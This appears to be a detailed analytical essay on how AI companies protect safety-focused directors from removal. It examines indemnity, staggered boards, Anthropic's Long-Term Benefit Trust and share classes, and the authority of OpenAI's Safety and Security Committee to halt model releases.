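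Supermajority rules are more useful for making the certificate harder to amend. They slow down a narrow majority, but a large enough group can still rewrite it. The threshold can also be easier to meet than it sounds. If one stockholder already has half the votes, a two-thirds rule requires only a third of the remaining votes. In the design that Morley and colleagues described, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust arrangement, and with it the trust's power, without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose over time. They called this route a failsafe for stockholders.

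A company can give a *regulator* the right to approve certain changes, or at least to hear about them first. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated governance terms with OpenAI in 2025. A right of consent lets the regulator block board packing, changes to a committee's powers and amendments to the certificate, if the agreement lists them. A right to notice only gives the regulator a chance to object or sue before a change takes effect. Liquid Audio's board added its two seats about a month before the election, and MM had to challenge them afterwards. Neither right helps a director who resigns under pressure, and both lose their value if a new official has other priorities.

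### Protecting the director as a person

Requiring a company to publish its reasons for removing a director discourages bad decisions. If the director can publish a reply, employees and the press can compare the two accounts. The rule would be most useful when the real reason is embarrassing, and much weaker when the people in charge are willing to admit they disagreed with the director. It also needs to cover resignations and non-renewals, or opponents will pressure the director to resign or decline to renew the director's term instead.

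Directors who face legal threats need their own lawyer, because the company's lawyer may be working with the executives they oppose. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer tried to intimidate her during the 2023 crisis. A company can agree in advance to pay for independent counsel chosen by those directors.

*Indemnity* is a company's promise to cover a director's legal costs and, in many cases, any damages. Under section 145 of the Delaware Code, a company must pay the costs of a director who successfully defends a claim. In most other cases, it may pay if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. It may also advance money during the lawsuit, provided the director promises to repay it if the indemnity turns out not to apply.

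The word "may" in Section 145 is a problem for a director whom the rest of the board wants to punish. By default, directors who are not parties to the lawsuit can decide whether a current director qualifies for indemnity, so if someone sues only the safety-focused directors, their opponents could decide. Section 145 lets a company promise more, and if the promise is in the certificate or bylaws, the company normally cannot cancel it after the events that led to the lawsuit. A director would be wise to get that promise before joining the board.

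Counsel and indemnity remove the fear of ruinous costs as a reason to resign, but they don't affect a vote to remove the director. The statute's rule on advance payment covers only the costs of defending a lawsuit, so a director who wants to sue over an unlawful removal would need a separate agreement.

### A proposal written for AI companies

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) proposes that removing a member of an AI company's ethics board should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Under this proposal, the company could never remove members for the substance of their decisions. An ethics board promotes ethical behaviour at the company, for instance by reviewing releases, and would usually advise the board of directors.

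Their last condition goes further than a rule allowing removal only for cause, because it explicitly bars removal for the reason that matters most for safety. It still depends on somebody judging the true motive for a removal. A member who votes against a release in March and loses the seat in April over a late conflict-of-interest form may have a good case, but would have to prove that the vote was the real reason.

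The past failures that Schuett and colleagues describe suggest that protecting individual members isn't enough. Google shut down its external AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about two of the members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 because the company had not consulted them before announcing plans for taser-equipped drones in schools. Limits on removing members would not have saved either body. Schuett and colleagues therefore consider an external board with its own legal identity, whose decisions could bind the company by contract. They expect few companies to accept such a board, and note that the worst legal consequence of ignoring its decisions would be liability for breach of contract.

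Companies could apply the proposal to directors, but only with changes. In a Delaware company with annual elections, the VAALCO ruling would prevent the certificate from allowing stockholders to remove directors only for cause, and requiring a special majority for removal is also legally doubtful. A company could get around this by giving an outside appointer its own class of stock. The appointer could bind itself, in its founding documents, to remove a director only for misconduct or incapacity. The general stockholders would lose no rights, since they never had the power to remove that director without cause.

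An amendment lock could then require the appointer's consent to any change in the board's size or its safety committee's powers. This combination protects against dismissal, board packing and the transfer of decisions, but not against resignation under pressure. The best available responses to that are legal counsel, indemnity and a quick replacement.

### The removal of US agency heads

The US government has long used removal for cause. Congress gave the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seven-year terms and allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Courts at first applied that decision broadly to other multimember boards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

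The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended the protection. In early 2025, after the FTC's former chair resigned, the commission had two Republicans and two Democrats. In March, President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave no cause under the statute and instead told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered the government to let Slaughter do her job, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

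On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected President, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. Otherwise, voters could not hold him responsible for what those officials did. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says the decision allows presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

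The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for cause. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, he wrote to her that he had reason to believe she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision a narrow ruling that the administration had not allowed Cook to argue her case.

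*Slaughter* is about the separation of powers, so it has no direct effect on company boards, but the events behind it are familiar. A body was evenly split, and someone with power over its membership ended the split by removing the members on one side. Their legal protection had lasted 91 years before a President tested it and a court withdrew it. Slaughter's case took 15 months from dismissal to final ruling, and an AI company could release several products in that time. A protected director therefore needs a way to stay in office during a dispute, as Cook did under a preliminary injunction.

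*Cook* suggests that companies should require notice and a hearing before they remove a director for cause. A hearing can't protect a director who did what they are accused of, but it makes it harder to remove one on a flimsy accusation. *Slaughter* weakens the protection of requiring a federal agency to approve changes to an AI company's board, because a President could probably now replace officials who refused. Requiring consent from a state attorney general is less exposed to this problem, because state attorneys general don't answer to the President.

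### The entrenchment objection

Roberts's argument about accountability applies to companies too. *Entrenchment* is protection so strong that nobody can remove poor directors either. A director might block useful products out of excessive caution, stop paying attention or gradually come to agree with management, and the rules would still protect them. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

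Economists have tested a version of this objection by studying staggered boards. They usually measure a company's value by *Tobin's Q*, which compares its market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Companies with staggered boards tend to have a lower Q. This could mean that protecting directors lowers a company's value, or that struggling companies are more likely to adopt staggered terms.

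Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2013), in *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, followed companies from 1978 to 2011 and found that value rose at those that adopted staggered boards and fell at those that dropped them. Companies with lower values were also more likely to adopt staggered boards, which helps explain the results of earlier studies. Cremers and Sepe (2016), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, urged investors' advisers to end their blanket opposition to staggered boards.

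Other researchers concluded that staggered boards themselves did not drive the differences in value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2017) summarises their study, which covers 1991 to 2013. They traced the apparent harm to other variables, including an index of governance provisions that often accompany staggered boards. When they used the same method as Cremers and his colleagues, they found the same benefits, but that method treats each company's unmeasured characteristics as constant, which is a strong assumption over 23 years.

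Two natural experiments avoid some of these difficulties, but their results conflict. In 1990 Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on every company incorporated there, so the results were not skewed by struggling companies choosing to adopt them. Daines, Li and Wang (2016) found that the average Tobin's Q of those companies rose, and that the effect was stronger at innovative ones. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, another version of this research, attributes at least part of the gain at innovative companies to higher spending on research and equipment and to valuable patents. The explanation is that outside investors can't easily judge long research projects, and protected directors can continue them when investors are impatient.

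*Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* examines two Delaware rulings. The Court of Chancery upheld bylaws that weakened staggered boards, and the state's Supreme Court then overturned the decision. The affected companies gained value after the first ruling and lost value after the second, especially small or underperforming companies and those in industries with many takeovers. Investors evidently thought staggered boards made those companies worth less.

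The evidence does not show that protecting directors generally harms or helps a company. The Massachusetts result is the most relevant to AI companies, which also depend on research that outsiders struggle to assess. Protecting directors might preserve time for safety testing in the same way as for a long research project. But this is an analogy, because all of these studies measured value to stockholders. A safety-focused director who does the job well by delaying a dangerous release may lower the share price.

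These studies also examine protecting whole boards from investors, while the proposals for AI companies would protect particular seats, often from executives as well. Protecting only a few seats entrenches fewer people. Term limits also reduce entrenchment. At Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, members serve three years and can renew twice, according to Schuett and colleagues. Whoever controls renewal can drop a poor member, but can also pressure a good one by threatening not to renew their term. A single longer term with no renewal would remove that threat, and a poor director would still leave when it ended.

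## Anthropic's trust and the directors it elects

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds its own class of stock, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. The founders control the election of the other three. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, and its shares began trading on 19 November. In the prospectus, Anthropic added a founder vote that public investors cannot outnumber, and may have given founders and employees a way to overrule the trust together.

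### How the trust works

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 because it thought being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders, or give them a personal reason to side with the public. Anthropic wanted its directors to have that wider accountability and a reason to side with the public before it faced decisions with effects far beyond its own business.

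The LTBT is legally a *purpose trust*, which holds property to pursue an aim, here the same as Anthropic's stated public benefit. It therefore has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees mismanage the property, as they could in an ordinary trust. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement instead, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The stockholders' right probably applies only when trustees break the trust's own rules, though some critics feared that investors could use it to direct the trustees.

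The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes as a single share with no claim on profits and no ordinary vote. Its holder can elect and remove the directors in certain seats.

The number of those seats grew in stages, depending on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised. In December 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and a company spokesperson said it would eventually elect three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust can now elect four of them. Founders and investors therefore had some time to see how the trustees worked before the trustees could elect a majority.

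The trust has five seats. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. Trustees can therefore easily remove a colleague by waiting a few months and declining to renew the term, whether that colleague has stopped paying attention or simply disagrees with them.

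Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. The leaders can ignore the advice, but the trustees choose most of the company's board.

### The directors it has chosen

The trust was slow to use its power. Its first appointee, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. The trust's appointees became a majority only in 2026, after it added Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Longterm Wiki, a site that checks claims by machine, dates the end of the phase-in to November 2024. If that is right, the trust could have elected a majority more than a year earlier.

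Hastings had sat on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. He had also given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's "societal challenges", a term that covers safety but also other issues such as jobs and schools. Hastings is now the lead independent director.

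None of the four built a career in AI safety. They know how to run or oversee large organizations, experience that OpenAI's board seemed to lack in November 2023. Liddell and Narasimhan now have a mandate to think about risk because they sit on the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan counts as a safety-focused director because of this assignment, not because of Anthropic's stated reasons for appointing him.

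### Turnover among the trustees

The trustees have changed more than the directors. TheWrap's 2023 article identified Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson as early trustees with ties to effective altruism. Christiano left in April 2024, four months after another trustee, and the trust did not fill either seat quickly. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

By late October 2026 neither Christiano nor Robinson was a trustee. Kahn lists four trustees: Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Bernanke had joined in July and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global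 affairs officer.

Cuéllar gave up his seat on the trust when he took the job at Anthropic, so he didn't help choose directors while working for the company. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to please its executives while still on the trust, and a ban on holding its stock doesn't remove that reason. This weakness in the rules isn't evidence that Cuéllar did anything wrong. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce the temptation, though it might discourage some good candidates.

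His departure also left the trust short of members when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Just before Stubbs joined, the trust had three trustees. If they decided by simple majority, two people could have chosen most of the company's board.

### The shares and their votes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
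| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share on general matters, including three board seats | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the total on the same general matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

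Seven co-founders vote together through Founder LLC. Each has one vote, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F share. Any four therefore control the outcome of a general stockholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote". Issuing more Class A shares wouldn't change this, because the founders' voting power is fixed at 50.1%.

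Outside investors have less than the remaining 49.9%, since the founders also own Class A shares. The seven founders' holdings, as listed by Financial Express, total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and shares they vote on behalf of others.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, explains that Class F and Class A holders together elect the three remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair of the board, were to take two of these seats. Anthropic had yet to name the third director. As members of Founder LLC, both Amodeis can therefore vote on whether they stay on the board that supervises them.

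A founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. As members leave, fewer people control the 50.1%. With six members, a majority still takes four votes, so a 3–3 tie becomes possible. With five members, it takes three votes. With three members, two people could direct more than half the votes in a company worth over a trillion dollars. The Class F share begins to lose its power only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, and a transition period follows.

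Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic plans to give directors staggered three-year terms, which the Reuters report carried by KSL.com compares to US Senate terms. On a board of seven, one group would have three directors and the other two groups would have two each. Staggered terms would slow down a hostile investor who had bought a large block of Class A shares, at a time when the founders could no longer outvote such an investor. They might also slow down the trust, because Delaware law by default allows directors with staggered terms to be removed only for cause. The trustees' power to replace a disappointing director at any time would therefore depend on the wording of Anthropic's certificate.

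### Whether the trust fully controls all four seats

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in detail on his blog, thezvi, writes that the trust elects a majority of the board, "except one of those seats is trickier". The two Reuters reports don't mention this exception, and neither do Stokel-Walker and Financial Express when they describe the trust's power to elect and remove its directors.

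These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A news report that counts four seats may leave out a condition on one of them, and Mowshowitz was reading the filing more closely than most reporters would. His word "trickier" could mean several things. If the director only has to meet a qualification, such as being independent of management, the trust still chooses all four. If the founders or other stockholders must agree to the choice, the trust by itself controls only a minority of the board, three seats out of seven.

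The difference would matter most in a dispute. Suppose the board keeps approving releases that the trustees consider reckless, and the trustees want to replace all four of their directors. With full control, they could do so in a day. If they needed the founders' consent for the fourth, the founders could refuse, leaving the new directors one vote short of a majority. The trust certainly controls three seats and probably controls the fourth. The certificate's terms for the fourth seat are worth checking before relying on that majority.

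### Who can overrule the trust

A supermajority of stockholders could change the original arrangement without the trustees. Morley and colleagues also described two ways to change it with the trustees' agreement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

For several years outsiders didn't know how large that supermajority had to be. Longterm Wiki quotes part of a certificate from before the listing, which offered two routes starting one year after the phase-in ended. One included a 75% threshold for stock held by the founders, and the other required 85% of the voting power. The machine-checked extract is weak evidence, and its figures belong to the old share structure, so the 85% can't be assumed to apply to a company in which one share has 50.1% of the general vote.

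Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders' 50.1% isn't enough on its own, and the remaining votes come from the Class E shares. NDTV Profit confirms that employees vote only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's conclusion. The Reuters reports don't include the majority each group needs, so it is unclear how hard an override would be.

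In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no vote, but they forced the board to back down by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and on Mowshowitz's reading they could also join the founders in a lawful vote against the trust. He says an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock that employee has pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes might therefore be people who have given away much of their stake and have less to gain from a higher share price, though they may still want their charities to receive as much as possible.

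The board may also have a say. If overruling the trust requires a change to the certificate, which directors normally have to propose, the four trust-elected directors could refuse to propose it. But the founders' three directors would need only one of the four to change sides, so a single trust-elected director could help abolish the power that put them on the board.

### Where one vote could decide

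Four bodies affect the outcome, each with its own vote count. The table assumes that each decides by a simple majority of its members, which is certain for Founder LLC but only the usual rule for the others.

| Body | Members | Votes needed to act | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust, October 2026 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Founder LLC | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety and risk committee | 2 | 2 | 1 |

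In a serious conflict, the board would most likely split between the trust's four directors and the other three. It might not, because directors owe the same duties whoever elects them, and the third stockholder-elected director may turn out to be independent-minded. But the Amodeis would surely vote together on a motion to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders can replace the third director if they dislike how that person votes. If all three opposed the motion, it would need the votes of all four trust-elected directors, so any one of them could block it.

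The trust's votes can tie when it has an even number of members. If there are four trustees, two can block the removal of a director or the appointment of a new one. If a director elected by the trust resigned and neither the trustees nor the remaining trust-elected directors could agree on a successor, the board would have six members, three elected by the trust and three others. A motion to halt a release would fail on a 3–3 vote. One trustee's doubts about a candidate could therefore lead to a model's release, even though the trustees had not voted on the model.

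Filling the fifth seat would make ties less likely. But if the four sitting trustees split evenly over how hard to press Anthropic on safety, the fifth would have the deciding vote on every director and every later trustee.

If six of the seven founders split evenly, the undecided one casts the deciding vote. The Amodeis need two of the other five for a majority. Reuters describes the founders as having stayed united for the five years since they founded Anthropic, so close votes may be rare. One is most likely if a founder comes to believe the company is moving too fast, and that founder would need three allies.

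The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but three determined trustees could elect four directors who would. Opponents could stop them by persuading either a trustee or a director.

### The safety committee and decisions about releases

The safety and risk committee can act only if its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, agree. Either could therefore hold up a release that needed the committee's approval, or prevent the committee from objecting to one that didn't. By default, the committee would lack a quorum if one member fell ill, but if one resigned, the other would be a quorum alone and could act for the committee until the board filled the seat. With a third member, any two could act when the other was absent or unconvinced, and the company could use the new seat to add technical knowledge that Narasimhan and Liddell lack.

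The committee may not decide on releases at all. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board.

Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they didn't need the consent of either. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and Frazier's remark suggests that the board has not gained an obvious right to approve safeguard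 decisions.

If so, a release would go ahead unless the directors passed a motion to intervene, and the trust's four would again need all their votes to pass one. The trustees could not vote on the release. They could only advise, or replace directors for future decisions. Both bodies need to hear about a risky release early enough to act, so a rule requiring advance notice is of little use if the notice can come the evening before.

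So far, Anthropic's best-known acts of restraint seem to have come from management. In its prospectus, the company cites its limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and its choice not to develop image and video generation. These decisions show that its executives will give up some revenue, which reduces the need for a board to overrule them. But they aren't evidence of what the board would do if the executives didn't want to hold back.

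### Arguments about the design

When investors and customers asked whether Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He had some reason to be confident. OpenAI's directors answered to no stockholders and chose their own successors, whereas Anthropic's directors must consider investors' interests, and the trustees who appoint most of them don't run the company. If those trustees are unhappy with the chief executive, they have to work through the directors, which leaves time to reconsider.

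Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. She thought stability was one of the aims, but told TheWrap that she could see a similar crisis happening at Anthropic. Her view is the stronger one, because four of Anthropic's directors can dismiss its chief executive at a single meeting, just as four of OpenAI's did. But Anthropic has added an outside body that can replace directors who resign under pressure, which might have changed how OpenAI's crisis ended.

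Critics most often object to the founders' influence. The founders helped pick the first trustees, they elect three directors, and one of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that deals with board nominations and governance. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work, which would have kept Amodei off the committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control over the board makes it a "controlled company", even though the trust is meant to check the founders. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

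Anthropic answers that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together and have pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity, which weakens but does not remove the financial motive for a reckless release. Spreading the vote over seven people is also safer than giving it to one, as SpaceX did with Elon Musk. But founders who cannot be outvoted may ignore good advice as well as bad. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who tried to raise the problem.

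Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current membership supports his view. Anthropic says the trust should include expertise in AI safety, and Christiano brought it, but none of the four trustees listed in October 2026 is known mainly for work in that field. One reply is that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, so they may most need to be good judges of character. Stubbs also has long experience of weighing uncertain evidence and advises the US government on defence technology. This is a fair defence of each appointment but a weaker defence of the whole group, because people who don't know the field will find it hard to tell a real safety expert from someone who only sounds like one. The trust has a vacancy that it could fill with someone who can tell the difference.

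Critics also objected to how much Anthropic kept private. In the trust's early years, the company did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell what might cause the trust to lose its powers. Critics asked Anthropic to release the agreement, or at least let a trusted outsider read it, and to announce important changes promptly. Morley and colleagues had presented the trust as "a kind of modest experiment", and a company may want freedom to adjust an experiment. That argument became much weaker once the trust controlled a majority of the board. The listing has helped, because investors can now read about the share classes in a public filing and sue if it misleads them.

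The remaining worry is financial pressure. In 2024 TIME asked whether the structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in the previous year. Their Class N shares now give them no general vote. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, so it doesn't depend on new money from any investor. But it owes Google and Amazon more than $200 billion for computing over the coming years, whether or not it uses what it has ordered. A director who wants to delay a major release will have to consider those bills, even if nobody from either company attends board meetings.

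## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt a release

Anthropic's prospectus leaves unclear who has the final say over a dangerous model, while OpenAI's formal arrangements are clearer. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can halt a release by the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. California and Delaware made this power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. Outsiders know much less about how the committee votes, who could replace its members and what it did when OpenAI's models caused trouble in 2026.

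### From board committee to legal condition

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he helped to review his own company's releases. That September, OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers (*OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*). Altman stepped down from the committee. The directors, including Altman, set out its authority in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024.

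At that point the committee's power came from a board decision that the board could reverse. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have made that power largely irrelevant. The operating company would have become an ordinary public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would have run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education without controlling the business.

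Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, so she can sue to enforce the directors' duty to the mission. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the two offices negotiated terms for a new plan.

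The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The main difference is that OpenAI must now answer to someone outside the company if it withdraws that authority. Neither party can end the California memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a state court in San Francisco.

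### What the agreements require

The Foundation holds a special class of stock in the PBC, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to create other stock that votes on directors, to change its stated mission or to sell the company. But the Foundation's board is free to give up the Class N stock, and the Foundation would then lose these powers.

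Other stockholders have limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, explains that a two-thirds stockholder vote can dismiss a PBC director. Stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

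On safety and security issues, the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance those interests with others. A director who wants to hold back a model therefore doesn't have to argue that doing so will be profitable.

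The SSC oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It can therefore object to the thresholds themselves, without finding that executives broke them.

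The safety committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. The chair may attend all PBC board and committee meetings, and receives whatever the PBC's directors routinely receive, plus any other safety information they get. Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, not sit on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano became the second when he was appointed in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. California's version refers to a "current" director, which doesn't quite fit someone who joined later, but the purpose is the same.

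OpenAI must tell California about some changes, with different amounts of warning.

| Change | What California receives |
|---|---|
| Change of control, new PBC mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | At least 21 days' written notice |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| Material amendment to the contract on the SSC's approval right | A copy, "promptly" |
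| New or departing SSC members | No specific duty to notify |

Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That might include removing the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, though OpenAI could argue that replacing one director is routine. Neither Delaware nor California has a right to veto these changes.

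### Who could remove a committee member

The memorandum has no rule on who may remove an SSC member or for what reason. A board that appoints a committee can ordinarily change its membership, so whether SSC members keep their seats depends on the rest of the Foundation's board.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a later report from the same campaign, lists the ten directors the Foundation had before Christiano joined. All of them except Kolter also served on the PBC's board. If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors and six votes make a majority. The nine shared directors, including Altman, could then remove Kolter or Christiano from the committee with three more votes than they need.

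They could also keep both men and add members who oppose a halt, since the memorandum doesn't fix the committee's size. Two new members could turn a 3–2 majority for a halt into a 4–3 majority against it.

Kolter has a little extra protection as chair. The agreements name him only as the first chair, so the board may choose another, but his successor would have to be a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. Christiano is the only other person who qualifies, and a majority that disliked Kolter's caution would gain nothing by promoting Christiano. The majority could still recruit a more agreeable outsider or ask one of the shared directors to leave the PBC's board.

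The Foundation's directors also owe a legal duty to the mission. If they removed a committee member to get a profitable but dangerous model released, an attorney general could sue them for breaching that duty. The state would have to prove the motive, and the member might be off the committee for months while the case went on. The memorandum contains no better protection, though the Foundation's bylaws or the unpublished consent of September 2024 may.

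Enforcement has a similar problem. If the PBC ignored an order from the SSC, the Foundation could sue under the contract or dismiss the PBC's directors. But nearly all the Foundation directors who would make that decision also sit on the PBC's board. An attorney general is more likely than the Foundation to act against them.

### How a release decision works

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The SSC may intervene in that decision.

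The advisory group can't bind Altman, so the SSC is the first body in the chain that can overrule him. Its review comes last, after employees have tested the model and written up the results, and perhaps after the company has set a launch date. Kolter referred in court to the committee's "final review" of models, which suggests that it normally reviews them before release.

The Preparedness Framework is a poor guide to this last step. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't reflect the split between the Foundation and the PBC, or the power to halt a release that the attorneys general negotiated. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Breaching it can bring penalties under California law, but Not For Private Gain considers it weaker, partly because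 it mostly covers models released outside the company.

The committee also needs to know enough to disagree with the executives, but its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. However, the PBC must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation therefore seems able to fix any shortage of staff.

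### Counting the committee's votes

When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it named four members: Kolter as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Nicole Seligman, another director; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. O'Brien still counted four in November 2025. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano would join but didn't list the full committee. If there have been no other changes, the committee has five members. Its voting rule doesn't appear to be public, so the following count uses Delaware's default, a majority of the members present.

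If four members are present and split 2–2, a release that needs the committee's approval can't go ahead. If a release needs no approval and only an order from the committee can halt it, the same tie allows it to proceed.

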